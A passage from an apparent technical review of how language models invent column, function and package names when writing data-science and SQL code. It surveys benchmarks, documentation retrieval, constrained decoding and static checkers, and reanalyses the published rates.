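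Whether removing irrelevant columns is worth the risk of losing a needed one depends on the model. When Maamari and colleagues guaranteed that every needed column was present, removing irrelevant ones generally improved accuracy, most of all for weak models. With real selection methods, weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B still benefited, but stronger ones, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, did worse than with the full schema. This was because the stronger models could ignore irrelevant columns but could not recover a missing one. All these models date from 2024.

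More recent tests on BIRD also support including the full schema when it fits. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) found no method of selecting part of the schema that significantly improved accuracy. Selecting by matching words lowered the score of Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, by 4.2 points. The same method also saved few tokens, reducing the average prompt for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from 421 to 355.

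The Oracle study shows the same danger on a small scale. The first version of its lookup chose tables by keyword matching and scored 3.6 points below the handwritten list. It sometimes left out a table that the question didn't mention but the query needed to join two others. The revised version adds the neighbours of each matching table. It sends the full schema if no table matches, if the neighbours bring the total to at least six of the eight tables, or if the question matches fewer than three tables but contains several words such as "total" or "average".

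Software that supplies names can also lose them through ordinary bugs. In their later study, Mishra and colleagues loaded six databases into one index that identified tables by name alone. When two databases had a table with the same name, the later one overwrote the earlier one. One database lost five of its ten tables from the index this way, with no error message. The bug affected their measurements of prompt length but not their accuracy scores. A notebook tool that indexed dataframes by name across several open sessions could make the same mistake with `df`.

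With very large databases, only part of the schema can be included in the prompt. *AutoLink* (2025) notes that a large industrial schema may exceed the amount of text a model can accept. *APEX-SQL* (2026) describes a system that deliberately keeps extra columns, on the grounds that one missing column makes a correct query impossible.

In *CRUSH4SQL*, Kothyari, Dhingra and colleagues (2023) used invented names to search for real ones. One of their databases has 17,844 tables and columns, far too many for a prompt. They first asked GPT-3 to make up a small schema that could answer the question. For a question about club members older than 18, it might invent a `Club` table and a `Student` table with an `age` column. The software then searched the real database for the names closest in meaning and passed those to the model that wrote the query. This found more of the needed columns than searching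 with the question itself, because invented column names resemble real column names more closely than a sentence does. In the bicycle data, code that used the invented name `duration` would crash, but the name could help a search find `dur`.

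## Invented library functions and the effect of supplying documentation

Public function names such as `sort_values` appear in documentation and in much public code, unlike private column names such as `ride_min`. A model may have learned these functions in training, so adding documentation to the prompt can be unnecessary or even harmful.

Models get function names wrong for several reasons. Some public functions are rarely used, so the training data contains few examples of them. Libraries also rename and remove functions, so a model may have learned a name that the installed version lacks. Other functions are private, like column names, because an analyst or company wrote them for their own project.

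### Rare public functions

Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, measured how the rarity of an API function affects errors. (An API is the set of functions that a library or service offers to other programs.) Their benchmark, CloudAPIBench, has 622 short Python tasks, each requiring a call to one function from AWS or Azure, Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. The prompt contains the imports, the variables and a comment describing the next step, and stops just before the function name, as in `response = client.`. The model therefore has all the session context it needs except the library's documentation.

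The researchers estimated how often each function appeared in models' training data by counting its name in AWS or Azure code within The Stack v2, a large public collection of source code. They classed functions with up to 10 occurrences as low frequency, those with 11 to 100 as medium and the rest as high. For a model such as GPT-4o, whose training data is not public, these counts are only a proxy.

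They checked each call without contacting the cloud service. For every function they built a stub, an empty function that accepts the same arguments as the real one. For Azure's `delete_blobs`, which deletes stored files, a shortened stub might be:

```python
def delete_blobs(blobs, delete_snapshots=None, if_modified_since=None):
    pass
```

The call `delete_blobs(old_files)` matches this stub. `delete_blobs()` fails because it omits a required argument, and `delete_blobs(old_files, force=True)` fails because `force` is an invented parameter. The test does not check argument values, so a call that passes could still delete the wrong files.

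| Share of valid calls | High frequency | Medium frequency | Low frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B (2024) | 90.24% | 70.00% | 34.83% |
| StarCoder2-15B (2024) | 88.78% | 57.33% | 24.72% |
| StarCoder2-3B (2024) | 84.39% | 37.33% | 11.61% |

All four models, even the smallest, handled common functions well but failed on most rare ones. Among GPT-4o's invalid calls to rare functions, 53% used a function that does not exist, 34% passed the right function arguments it does not accept, and 13% used a different real function. GPT-4o therefore invented a function in about a third of the rare-function tasks.

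Invented names can follow the wording of the request, as PaChiNCo's `signupdate` did in ARCADE. Given the comment "Get latest upgrade details for compose deployment", CodeGemma-7B (2024) wrote `get_latest_upgrade_details` instead of the real function, `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`.

### When documentation helps and when it hurts

Jain and colleagues used the model's first attempt to search for documentation, much as Kothyari and colleagues used invented schemas to search for real tables. The model writes a call, the software finds functions with similar names and adds their documentation to the prompt, and the model writes the call again.

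The researchers first tested how much of the documentation a model needs. They always gave StarCoder2-3B the right entry and varied its contents:

| Documentation in the prompt | Average length in tokens | Valid calls, StarCoder2-3B (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.80% |
| Function name | 36 | 52.73% |
| Name and short description | 79 | 53.22% |
| Name and list of arguments | 53 | 86.82% |
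| Name, description and list of arguments | 95 | 87.14% |
| Full documentation | 685 | 88.75% |

Supplying only a function's name helped much less than supplying its name and arguments. Columns differ here too, because `trips["ride_min"]` needs only the right name. The full documentation page was about thirteen times as long as the name and argument list but added only two points. However, this test measured only validity, so it may understate how much descriptions help in getting the right result.

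A real documentation search sometimes returns the wrong entry. The researchers simulated this with a search that found the right function for only half the tasks, and added one entry to every prompt. GPT-4o's rate of valid calls to rare functions rose from 38.58% to 47.94%, but its rate for common functions fell by 39.02 percentage points.

| GPT-4o (2024) | High frequency | Medium frequency | Low frequency | All tasks |
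|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% | 66.40% |
| Documentation every time | 54.63% | 53.33% | 47.94% | 51.45% |
| Documentation only when a check calls for it | 94.15% | 82.00% | 55.43% | 74.60% |

When every prompt included documentation, all three groups ended up near 50%, which was also the share of tasks for which the search found the right entry. GPT-4o apparently called whichever function the prompt described, even when it would have written the correct call without documentation. The prompt encouraged this by introducing the entry with "Use the following API information as reference". The 39-point loss therefore comes from a search that is wrong half the time, and a better search would reduce it. For StarCoder2-3B, documentation hurt on common functions unless the search was right more than 80% of the time.

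The remedy in the last row checks the model's first attempt and retrieves documentation only if the function is missing from an index of real functions, or if the model gave any token of the function's name a probability below 0.8. For GPT-4o, this led to retrieval on 3% of the common-function tasks and 51% of the rare ones. Valid calls rose by 8.20 points overall compared with no documentation.

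The index catches an invented name even when the model was confident and the probability check would miss it. It doesn't catch a real function that does the wrong job or the right function with bad arguments, but the probability check can catch some of these errors. StarCoder2-3B's rate of valid calls to rare functions was 35.96% with the index alone, compared with 46.07% with documentation added every time.

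The probabilities can also indicate that a name is a guess. In the models tested, calls with low-probability names were more often invalid. In the bicycle example, the made-up probability of 45% for `duration` would fall below the 0.8 threshold and trigger a check of the table's columns. But the experiment covered only function names. A model might assign a high probability to a column called `date` even if the table lacks one, because so many tables have one.

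Retrieved material can also cause silent errors. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked for skewness and kurtosis, two measures of a distribution's shape. With retrieved material in the prompt, the model called `scipy.stats.skew` twice and stored the second result as the kurtosis. Both calls were valid, so the code gave no error.

### Functions that exist only in the user's project

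Private functions often have no documentation to retrieve. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared them with public functions in a project at Huawei. Four small open models made hallucinated calls in 12.75% of cases involving outside libraries and 85.25% of cases involving the project's own functions. When the models were given a list of valid functions, the average rate for the project's functions was still 44%.

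For their main experiment, they built APIHulBench from 98 Java projects started on GitHub between mid-2023 and mid-2024. It has 416 samples, each of which stops partway through a function, just before a call to something defined elsewhere in the project. One sample ends at `reaction.`, and the correct continuation is `willReact()`. CodeLlama-7B (2023) wrote `isReacting()` when the prompt contained only the unfinished function, and `getReact()` when the prompt also included similar code from the project. Both are sensible names for a Java method, but neither method exists.

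The researchers' system, MARIN, analyses the project without running it and adds what it finds to the prompt. This includes the functions available at that point in the code, the functions that the unfinished code already calls, and an outline of each imported file. The outline lists classes, data fields and function signatures (names and parameters) but omits the code inside the functions.

MARIN also restricts what the model can write, a technique called constrained decoding. Suppose the only valid functions are `setReact`, `willReact` and `willWait`, and that each capitalised part is a separate token. The system arranges them in a prefix tree, which branches wherever the names diverge:

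```text
set  -> React
will -> React
     -> Wait
```

After `reaction.`, the model can generate only `set` or `will`, however probable the token `get` is. After `will`, it can generate only `React` or `Wait`. A similar rule then requires empty brackets if the function takes no arguments and an argument list if it does.

Mathematically, the system has a score for every possible next token, *l*, and a mask, *M*, which is 1 for allowed tokens and 0 for the rest. The paper multiplies the two and picks the token with the highest result. (As printed, this would not always exclude a forbidden token, because its score becomes zero and an allowed token's score can be negative. Setting forbidden scores to minus infinity avoids the problem.)

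Chen and colleagues report two measures, both of which check two elements of each call, the function's name and its parameter pattern. The macro hallucination rate is the share of calls with at least one hallucinated element. The micro hallucination number is the average number of hallucinated elements per call. If one call out of four has both elements wrong and another has one wrong, the macro rate is 50% and the micro number is 0.75. The averages below cover six versions of CodeLlama (2023) and DeepSeekCoder (2024), with separate figures for calls in the first and second half of a function.

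| What the model received | Macro rate, first half | Macro rate, second half | Micro number, first half | Micro number, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished function only | 69.7% | 66.7% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Similar code from the project as well | 55.9% | 54.5% | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| MARIN | 17.3% | 12.0% | 0.19 | 0.13 |

The paper reports that MARIN reduced the micro number by an average of 67.52% and the macro rate by an average of 73.56% compared with retrieving similar code. The 67.52% figure matches only the calls in the first half of a function, so the rates in the table are a safer guide. On 109 samples from Huawei's internal projects, MARIN lowered the macro rate of the company's PanguCoder-11B from 85.45% to 25.45%.

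The information added to the prompt accounts for roughly three-quarters of the total reduction. When the researchers kept that information but removed the restriction on tokens, the macro rate rose by about 12 points but stayed far below the rate for the unfinished function alone.

Constrained decoding should make invented names almost impossible, so a remaining rate of 12–17% is surprisingly high. This is probably because the measure also counts real functions that the developer did not use. For every model and method in the main results, the macro rate and the share of calls with the developer's chosen function name add up to 100–104%. If models had often chosen other real functions and the measure had not counted these as invented, the total would be well below 100%. The rates are therefore better read as upper limits on invention.

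The same kind of tree could hold the columns of a table. After `trips["`, a model could then write only `start_stn`, `end_stn`, `ride_min` or `billed_min`, not `duration`. But it could still choose `billed_min` and cause a silent error. Building the tree is also harder in Python than in Java. Java code declares each variable's type, which shows what can follow `reaction.`, but Python code usually does not.

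### Functions that changed between versions

Suppose the analyst has loaded another month of rides into `new_trips` and asks the assistant to add them to `trips`. Two plausible answers are:

```python
trips = trips.append(new_trips)
trips = pd.concat([trips, new_trips])
```

The first line works in pandas 1.3. Version 1.4 deprecated `DataFrame.append`, so the method still worked but produced a warning, and version 2.0 removed it. In a session with pandas 2, the line raises an `AttributeError`, as a call to an invented method would. The second line works in both versions.

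The notebook's three cells don't show which version of pandas is installed, because `import pandas as pd` is the same in both sessions. Like a column list, the installed version is part of the session context. The analyst can look it up with `pd.__version__`, but a model that receives only the code cannot.

Old code gives models many chances to learn the removed method. *Towards Scalable Dataframe Systems* (2020) lists `append` among the most commonly used pandas functions in one million GitHub notebooks, although the count may include the `append` method of Python lists. Public notebooks also don't always record the version they need. *PandasBench* (2025) reports having to guess it for notebooks from Kaggle and replacing calls to `as_matrix()`, which its version of pandas lacked, with `to_numpy()`. A model trained on such notebooks can learn both the old and new names without learning which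 version each belongs to.

The problem is particularly common in pandas. *Evolution of Deprecated APIs and Their Replacements in Python Libraries* (2026) matches 830 deprecated classes, functions and methods with their replacements, and 124 of them are from pandas, more than from any other library in the dataset.

An assistant can avoid some version errors by choosing code that works in both old and new versions of a library, such as `pd.concat`. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) describes a benchmark that focuses on the harder cases. It runs generated solutions under old and new versions, including pandas 1.3.5 and 2.0.3, and discards any task whose solution works in both.

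Telling the model which library version to use does not solve the problem. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) contains 328 Python problems based on documented changes to 26 libraries. Each prompt states the required version, and the tests run with that version installed. Most of these versions were released before the models' training ended, so a model may have learned several conflicting forms of a function. In one problem, GPT-4o-mini (2024) used the parameter `bw` for a plot in seaborn 0.13.0, although that version required `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

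| Model | Version stated | Documentation added | One retry after a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |

The documentation search found only about half of the relevant entries, so better retrieval might help more. The retries used the error from a separate visible test. Such an error can reveal the fix, as in the seaborn problem, where the message included both replacement parameters. But an ordinary `AttributeError` for `append` would not necessarily mention `pd.concat`. The scores also include failures unrelated to versions.

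Wu and colleagues tested models on tasks that specified the versions of several libraries at once. GPT-4.1-mini (2025) solved 27.8% of the tasks when it wrote the code from scratch and 53.3% when it adapted code that worked with other versions. DeepSeek-V3 (2024) solved 23.9% and 66.2%, respectively. The existing code probably helped because it already contained the logic of the solution. Retrieving documentation barely helped Llama 3.1 8B (2024), whose score for code written from scratch rose from 14.6% to 15.2%.

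Some correct answers were also likely to break later. On tasks chosen because they involved deprecated functions, Llama 3.1 8B solved 30.5% when those functions were allowed and 22.0% when they were not. More than a quarter of its working solutions therefore used functions that a future version of the library could remove, as pandas did with `append`.

Library changes released after a model's training make it easier to tell names the model learned in training from names it took from the prompt. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes made to Python data libraries after December 2023, including 15 in pandas 2.2, and tested eleven models trained on earlier data. Every prompt described the change, and in one condition it also included the function's documentation.

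Adding the documentation raised the share of answers that tried to use the change, from 74.64% to 92.87%. Among those answers, the share that ran rose from 42.55% to 66.36%. Across all answers, the share that both used the change and ran rose from about 34% to 58%. The researchers checked only whether the code ran, not whether its results were correct.

Modified functions were the hardest for models to use, even though the models had probably seen earlier versions of them. The researchers suggest that the familiar pattern interferes with the new instructions. Among GPT-4o-mini's answers that tried to use the modified functions' changes, adding documentation lowered the share of code that ran from 77.7% to 70.2%. With a newly added function, there is no old pattern to interfere, but the model depends entirely on the prompt for information about it.

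Current models still sometimes choose outdated library versions. In tests described in *YUL* (2026), coding agents had to declare which version of a library a project should use. Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) chose an outdated one in 42 of 146 runs (29%), and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (2026) did so in 54 of 139 (39%). These choices can lead to code that uses the wrong functions, although the versions themselves are real and not invented.

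Looking up a library's version appears to help models avoid outdated ones. In projects using Maven, a tool that manages Java libraries, Claude Opus 5.5 checked the public library index before writing in 24 of 30 runs and chose an outdated version in 6. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash checked it in 14 of 30 runs and chose an outdated version in 19. The models differ in other ways too, which may explain some of the gap. A lookup can also return old information, and DeepSeek twice used a search service whose index was out of date.

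### Imports, methods and parameters in code completion

*DELULU* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) tests for invented names in code completion, where a model fills a gap using the code before and after it. The benchmark has 1,951 pairs of completions in seven programming languages, including 374 in Python. Each pair contains a correct completion and one with an invented import, method, parameter or variable. The researchers ran both to confirm that the correct one worked and the other caused the expected error.

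They used the pairs to have open models fill the gaps and newer models review the existing completions. To get a pair right, a reviewer had to accept the correct completion and reject the invented one.

| Kind of name | Filled gap failed to run, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (2024) | Pair misjudged, Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Pair misjudged, GPT-5.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import | 22.9% | 16.6% | 32.1% |
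| Method | 14.9% | 5.4% | 15.8% |
| Parameter | 9.4% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| Variable | 10.0% | 1.9% | 5.4% |

Imports were the hardest in both tests. A reviewer can often recognise an undefined variable from the surrounding code, but has to know a library to tell whether one of its modules exists. One invented completion was `from Pillow import Image`. People install this popular image library as Pillow, but have to import it as `PIL`.

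The researchers deliberately kept pairs that had misled the models they used for screening, so the benchmark is harder than ordinary code and these error rates don't represent everyday use. A model can also fill a gap incorrectly without inventing a name. Only about 1% of the completions from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B resembled the prepared invention more than the correct answer, but that figure excludes any other names the model made up, so the rate of invention on these gaps is uncertain. The benchmark also doesn't measure how often the newer models in the table invent names when they write code themselves.

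The benchmark includes only inventions that cause an error, which leaves out some of the most troublesome ones. It has just 22 pairs for invented parameters in Python because many Python functions accept any named argument without raising an error. If such a function ignores an invented parameter, the code runs without the setting the analyst asked for.

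## How often data-science code uses library features that do not exist

CloudAPIBench and DELULU concentrate on names that models find hard, so they can't show how often invented functions appear in ordinary data-science code. Miranda-Pena and colleagues give closer evidence of this, having run six models' answers to three sets of Python problems that require libraries. DS-1000 covers seven data-science libraries. ODEX covers 79, and the researchers used 550 of its 945 problems. BigCodeBench has 1,140 problems and covers 139 libraries. None of the problems includes a notebook session, so the results mostly concern what models know about public libraries.

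In their abstract, the researchers report that models used non-existent library features in 8.1–40% of responses. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the same range as a share of errors, and their tables support that second reading. The 8.1% belongs to GPT-4 on DS-1000, and it is a share of the answers that failed to run:

| Share of failed runs | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
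| Claude 3 (2024) | 9.1% | 20.4% | 30.1% |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 9.7% | 15.8% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 8.1% | 13.7% | 36.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B (2024) | 22.3% | 23.8% | 44.9% |
| Granite 3B (2024) | 17.2% | 24.0% | 43.9% |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | 25.4% | 31.3% | 31.8% |

Of GPT-4's 1,000 answers on DS-1000, 768 ran and 232 failed. If 8.1% of the failures involved a non-existent feature, that is about 19 answers, or 1.9% of the total. If *r* is the share of failed runs that involve a non-existent feature and *e* is the execution rate, the share of all answers that fail this way is *r* × (1 − *e*).

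The paper also gives the share of all answers for the three small models, which allows a check of this formula. The formula reproduces the published figures on BigCodeBench, but its results are 10–13% too high on DS-1000 and can be more than double the published figures on ODEX. The table below therefore leaves the larger models' ODEX cells empty.

| Share of all answers | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
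|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, published | 10.4% | 5.4% | 22.2% |
| Granite 3B, published | 10.4% | 8.9% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, published | 6.7% | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| Claude 3, calculated | about 2.4% | – | 6.3% |
| GPT-3.5, calculated | about 2.6% | – | 8.0% |
| GPT-4, calculated | about 1.9% | – | 7.5% |

The models compare differently depending on whether the rate is a share of failures or a share of all answers. On DS-1000, Qwen3 8B has the worst rate as a share of failures but the best of the small models as a share of answers, because it fails less often. On BigCodeBench, Gemma's rate is only slightly higher than GPT-4's in the first table but three times as high in the second.

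### What the count includes

The researchers identify library hallucinations by four of Python's error types. Applied to the bicycle session, the rule works like this:

```python
# counted
import tripstats                                # ModuleNotFoundError
from pandas import read_trips                   # ImportError
by_stn.top_n(10)                                # AttributeError
by_stn.sort_values("med_min", descending=True)  # TypeError
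trips.duration                                  # AttributeError
trips["start_stn"] + 1                          # TypeError

# not counted
trips["duration"]                               # KeyError
df.head()                                       # NameError
trips["billed_min"].median()                    # no error
```

The first four lines contain an invented module, function, method and parameter, respectively, which are the errors the researchers set out to measure. The fifth contains an invented column, which counts only because the code refers to it with a dot. The sixth contains no invented name, but tries to add a number to a column of text.

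Calling a real method on the wrong kind of object also counts. `trips[["ride_min", "billed_min"]].mean()` returns a labelled list, which has a `sort_values` method. With only one column, `trips["ride_min"].mean()` returns a plain number, and calling `sort_values` on that raises an `AttributeError`.

Some of the paper's examples are names that exist elsewhere. In one, the model passes `suffixes` to `pd.DataFrame`, although the parameter belongs to `pd.merge`. In another, it imports `numpy_indexed`, a real package that evidently wasn't installed in the test environment. The model didn't invent that package, and an analyst who hadn't installed it would get the same error.

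For data analysis, the omissions matter more than these borderline cases. Undefined variables caused 45% of JuPyT5's crashes in ExeDS, and this measure would have counted none of them. GPT-4's overall rate of invented names on DS-1000 is therefore uncertain. It is unlikely to be much above 23.2%, the share of answers that crashed, because an invented name normally stops the code. It could also be below 1.9%, because some of the answers behind that figure may contain only real names.

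### Three ways to check the code without running it

mypy and Pyright are static analysis tools that programmers already use on their own code. mypy relies mainly on type annotations, notes in which a programmer states what kind of value a variable holds, while Pyright works out more of the types itself. Miranda-Pena and colleagues gave both tools type stubs, files that list a library's functions with their parameters. A tool that knows `by_stn` is a dataframe can look up `sort_values` in the stubs and find that it has no `descending` parameter.

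The third checker is a grammar, a set of rules for what text can come next. The researchers generated the rules automatically from docstrings, the descriptions that libraries include with their functions. For instance, after `np.`, the grammar accepts only names that the NumPy library contains.

The grammar checks a call only if it starts with the library's name or usual abbreviation, so it missed an error in one answer where the model imported `CountVectorizer` by name and gave it an invented parameter, `punctuation_pattern`. This limit is serious for notebooks, where most calls start with a variable such as `trips`. The grammar also rejected some correct code, including `tf.int32`, because it was missing from the docstrings.

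For comparison, the researchers asked o3-mini, a 2025 model, whether each piece of code would run. The ranges below cover all six models:

| Library hallucinations detected | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyright | 39–85% | 26–71% | 14–44% |
| mypy | 26–53% | 12–70% | 3–10% |
| Grammar | 13–20% | 8–18% | 6–19% |
| o3-mini | 26–78% | 2–34% | 14–50% |

Pyright did best overall, and the 14–85% range in the paper's abstract comes from its results. It also raised many false alarms. Of the GPT-4 answers it flagged, only 50% on DS-1000, 43% on ODEX and 34% on BigCodeBench contained an error.

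Even the successful detections look weaker on inspection. The researchers read 200 of the counted failures from each benchmark, split equally among Claude 3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Granite 3B. They recorded whether mypy or Pyright had flagged the answer, whether the flag was for the right reason, and whether any static method could plausibly have caught the fault.

| mypy or Pyright, sampled failures | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
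|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 56.7% | 19.0% | 23.0% |
| Flagged for the right reason | 37.6% | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| Within reach of a static method | 77.0% | 70.5% | 48.5% |

On ODEX, about four in five flagged answers were flagged for something other than the error that stopped the code, so a programmer who followed such a warning would edit the wrong line.

The last row is the paper's estimated ceiling, 48.5–77%, which is a judgement about what better tools might do. No tool has achieved it. When two annotators judged the same cases, they agreed about 90% of the time. The researchers see the most room for improvement in tracking how an object's type changes through a program, as in the `mean()` example above.

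### Why a wrong column name passes

The ceiling applies only to the four counted error types, so it says nothing about `trips["duration"]`. A type checker handles that line very differently from an invented parameter:

```python
trips = pd.read_csv("trips.csv")
trips.sort_values("dur", descending=True)  # reported
trips["duration"]                          # accepted
```

The stubs can list the parameters of `sort_values` because they are the same for every dataframe, but the columns depend on the file. The checker treats `trips` as a dataframe whatever the file contains, and it accepts `"duration"` because any string is allowed there. *Safe-DS* (2023), which proposes a language for safer data science, describes the same problem when columns change. A type system treats column names as ordinary strings, so it does not detect code that still uses an old name.

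Newer tools try to track columns. One is Pyrefly, a type checker with experimental support for tables. According to its *DataFrames* documentation, Pyrefly never reads the contents of data files, so a pandas table loaded from a CSV file has no known columns, and an invented one raises no warning. Pyrefly accepts unknown columns even if the code itself lists the table's contents, because pandas lets later code add a column whose name is known only when the program runs. It is stricter with Polars, another dataframe library, whose usual operations return a new table instead of changing the old one. If the code declares the original columns of a Polars table, Pyrefly can report the use of a column's old name after an earlier line renamed it.

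frame-check, a small experimental tool, does report missing pandas columns. In its example, the code creates a table with the columns `Name`, `Age`, `City` and `Salary`, then asks for `customer_id`. But analysts seldom type their data into the notebook, and `trips.csv` would give a tool that reads only code nothing to compare against.

Letting the checker read the file's header helps, though less than one might expect. The R analysis in *Inferring the Shape of Data Frames in R Programs using Abstract Interpretation* does this whenever the file is available. Across 33,314 scripts from published research, it determined a table's exact shape for 0.9% of operations. In the 1,437 scripts with all their data files, the figure was 4.2%. An exact shape includes the number of rows, which the analysis cannot predict after a filter, so these figures understate how often it identified the columns. It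 warned of invalid columns or positions in 275 scripts, but only 40 seemed to have a real fault. The checker in the Oracle study had an easier task because the database's catalogue listed every column.

### What repair and restriction achieved

Miranda-Pena and colleagues next asked o3-mini to repair the answers that had failed, with or without a checker's findings. Without them, the share of GPT-4's 1,000 DS-1000 answers that ran rose from 76.8% to 85.3%, but the share that were correct rose only from 47.7% to 49.3%. Most of the repairs that stopped a crash therefore produced code that ran but gave a wrong result. Repair worked far better on ODEX, where the share of GPT-4's answers that ran rose by 10.5 percentage points and the share that were correct rose by 8.0 points.

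Pyright's findings added little. With them, GPT-4's repaired answers on DS-1000 were correct 48.7% of the time, slightly less often than without them.

On BigCodeBench, repair without a checker reduced the share of all answers that failed because of non-existent features. By the formula above, that share fell from 7.5% to 6.2% for GPT-4. For Gemma 2 2B it fell from 22.2% to 9.6%, so a stronger model removed more than half of a weak model's counted errors. The researchers conclude that repair left the hallucination rate unchanged, but they measured it as a share of the remaining failures, and the number of failures fell. Non-existent features caused 36.6% of GPT-4's failures before repair and 35.4% after.

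They also used the grammar during generation to stop the small models from writing names that are not in the documentation. The rate of counted errors fell in six of the nine combinations of model and benchmark and rose in the other three. Accuracy fell in six of the nine. For Qwen3 8B on DS-1000, accuracy dropped from 34.2% to 29.9%, while the rate of counted errors fell only from 6.7% to 6.6%. The restriction also added about 12 seconds per answer.

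The result was poor partly because a valid name is not always a useful one. When asked for a horizontal stem plot, a model without the grammar used a parameter that the plotting function did not accept. With the grammar, all its parameters were valid, but the plot was still wrong. MARIN, Chen and colleagues' system for Java projects, achieved a much larger reduction. It could look up which functions a particular variable offers, whereas this grammar can't track variables.

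### When the benchmark is at fault

The same sample of 600 failures shows how much of the count comes from the tests. The researchers assigned each failure a cause:

| Cause of the counted failure | DS-1000 | ODEX | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow of data or control through the code | 57.1% | 42.4% | 34.2% |
| Conflict with the library's definitions | 14.7% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Logic that depends on the data | 8.5% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
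| Problem leaves the input or output unclear | 1.1% | 36.9% | 34.1% |
| Error in the test itself | 2.8% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| Test accepts only some valid solutions | 15.8% | 4.0% | 11.6% |

The paper's statement that over 30% of apparent hallucinations come from underspecified problems holds for ODEX and BigCodeBench but not for DS-1000. A typical underspecified problem in BigCodeBench refers to a "dataset" without specifying its type. The model writes code for a dataframe, but the test supplies a NumPy array, and the code calls a method that arrays don't have. Python raises an `AttributeError`, which counts as a library hallucination even though the method exists for dataframes.

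Miranda-Pena and colleagues link the ambiguity to prompt length. ODEX prompts average 88 characters, while DS-1000 prompts average 872. Length can't fully explain the ambiguity, since BigCodeBench prompts average 663 characters and are almost as ambiguous as those in ODEX.

On BigCodeBench, the last three rows of the table add up to 52.2%. If the same share of GPT-4's counted errors were not the model's fault, about 3.6% of its answers would contain an error it caused, rather than 7.5%. The same adjustment on DS-1000 gives about 1.5%, which reduces the difference between the benchmarks from roughly fourfold to just over twofold. These figures are rough because the sample pools four models. Still, a published rate depends partly on how carefully the problems were written, and rates from different benchmarks can differ for that reason alone.

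The researchers tested how much the faulty problems mattered by removing the ones they had found, 6.1% of BigCodeBench and 7.7% of ODEX. The models kept almost the same ranking, and the rates in the constrained-decoding test changed by less than one point on average. But the researchers removed only problems identified in the sample, so many vague ones probably remained.

*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of two sets of text-to-SQL problems that found annotation errors in 52.8% of BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of Spider 2.0-Snow.

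Analysts' own requests are often vague too, and the code would also crash in a real session, so these failures are more than artefacts. In such cases the analyst needs a statement of the input's type, which better knowledge of the library would not supply.

### Which published rates can stand side by side

In Harikumar's test of GPT-4.1 (2025), outdated library calls, missing modules and misused functions caused about 26 failures in 300 tasks, or 9%. This is roughly comparable to GPT-4's 7.5% on BigCodeBench, but Harikumar counted a task as failed if any of three attempts went wrong, which raises the rate.

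Other headline figures cannot be converted into a rate of nonexistent library features in data-science code, because they measure different things. In *RubberDuckBench* (2026), an average of 58.3% of answers contained a hallucination, but the models were answering questions about existing code, and a false remark about a project was enough to count. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models requests that no code can satisfy. Nearly half of the resulting hallucinations would fail at installation, import or compilation, and 43% would run, with only a false claim to reveal them. Rumiantsau and Fokeev count any confident wrong answer as a hallucination, including adding up daily stock figures, even if every column is real.

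Studies of package names often count invented names rather than answers that contain them. Miranda-Pena and colleagues cite one in which GPT-4 Turbo (2023) invented package names 4% of the time and CodeLlama-7B (2023) 26%. An attacker can register a commonly invented name and fill the package with malicious code, so a wrong import may install something harmful instead of failing. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) traced 38.9% of the most frequently invented Rust package names to other languages or platforms. Newer models still make this kind of mistake when the names are unfamiliar. *Skills That Don't Exist*, a 2026 study of add-ons for AI agents, found invented names in 6.5% of recommendations from GPT-5.4-mini and 36.7% of those from Claude Opus 4.7.

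### Rates for newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the count by Miranda-Pena and colleagues on a model released in 2026. Crash rates give an approximate upper limit instead, and they also include `KeyError` and `NameError`. In the experiment by Hill and colleagues, GPT-5.1's code crashed in 4.0% of pandas answers, so invented names stopped the code in at most one answer in 25. GPT-4's crash rate on DS-1000 was nearly six times as high, though the problems differ and Hill and colleagues supplied the column names.

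*Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026) examines the errors of Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, on a database with 25 tables and 304 columns. The prompts described the database's schema. Most of the execution errors came from queries that exceeded a two-minute limit, and a few came from queries that used undefined columns or tables. After the model was given the error and retried once, the only execution errors left were timeouts and a single undefined column. The retry did not correct queries that ran but returned the wrong rows, such as those that confused two columns with similar names.

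Ma and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 104 harder questions that each required combining data from several databases. The best agent answered 57% correctly on the first attempt. Of the wrong answers, 90% came from a bad plan or a faulty implementation rather than from selecting the wrong data. The researchers had deliberately made the data messy. For example, they wrote the same book's identifier as `bid_123` in one table and `bref_123` in another, so an agent could name both columns correctly and still match no books.

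## Putting live session state into the prompt

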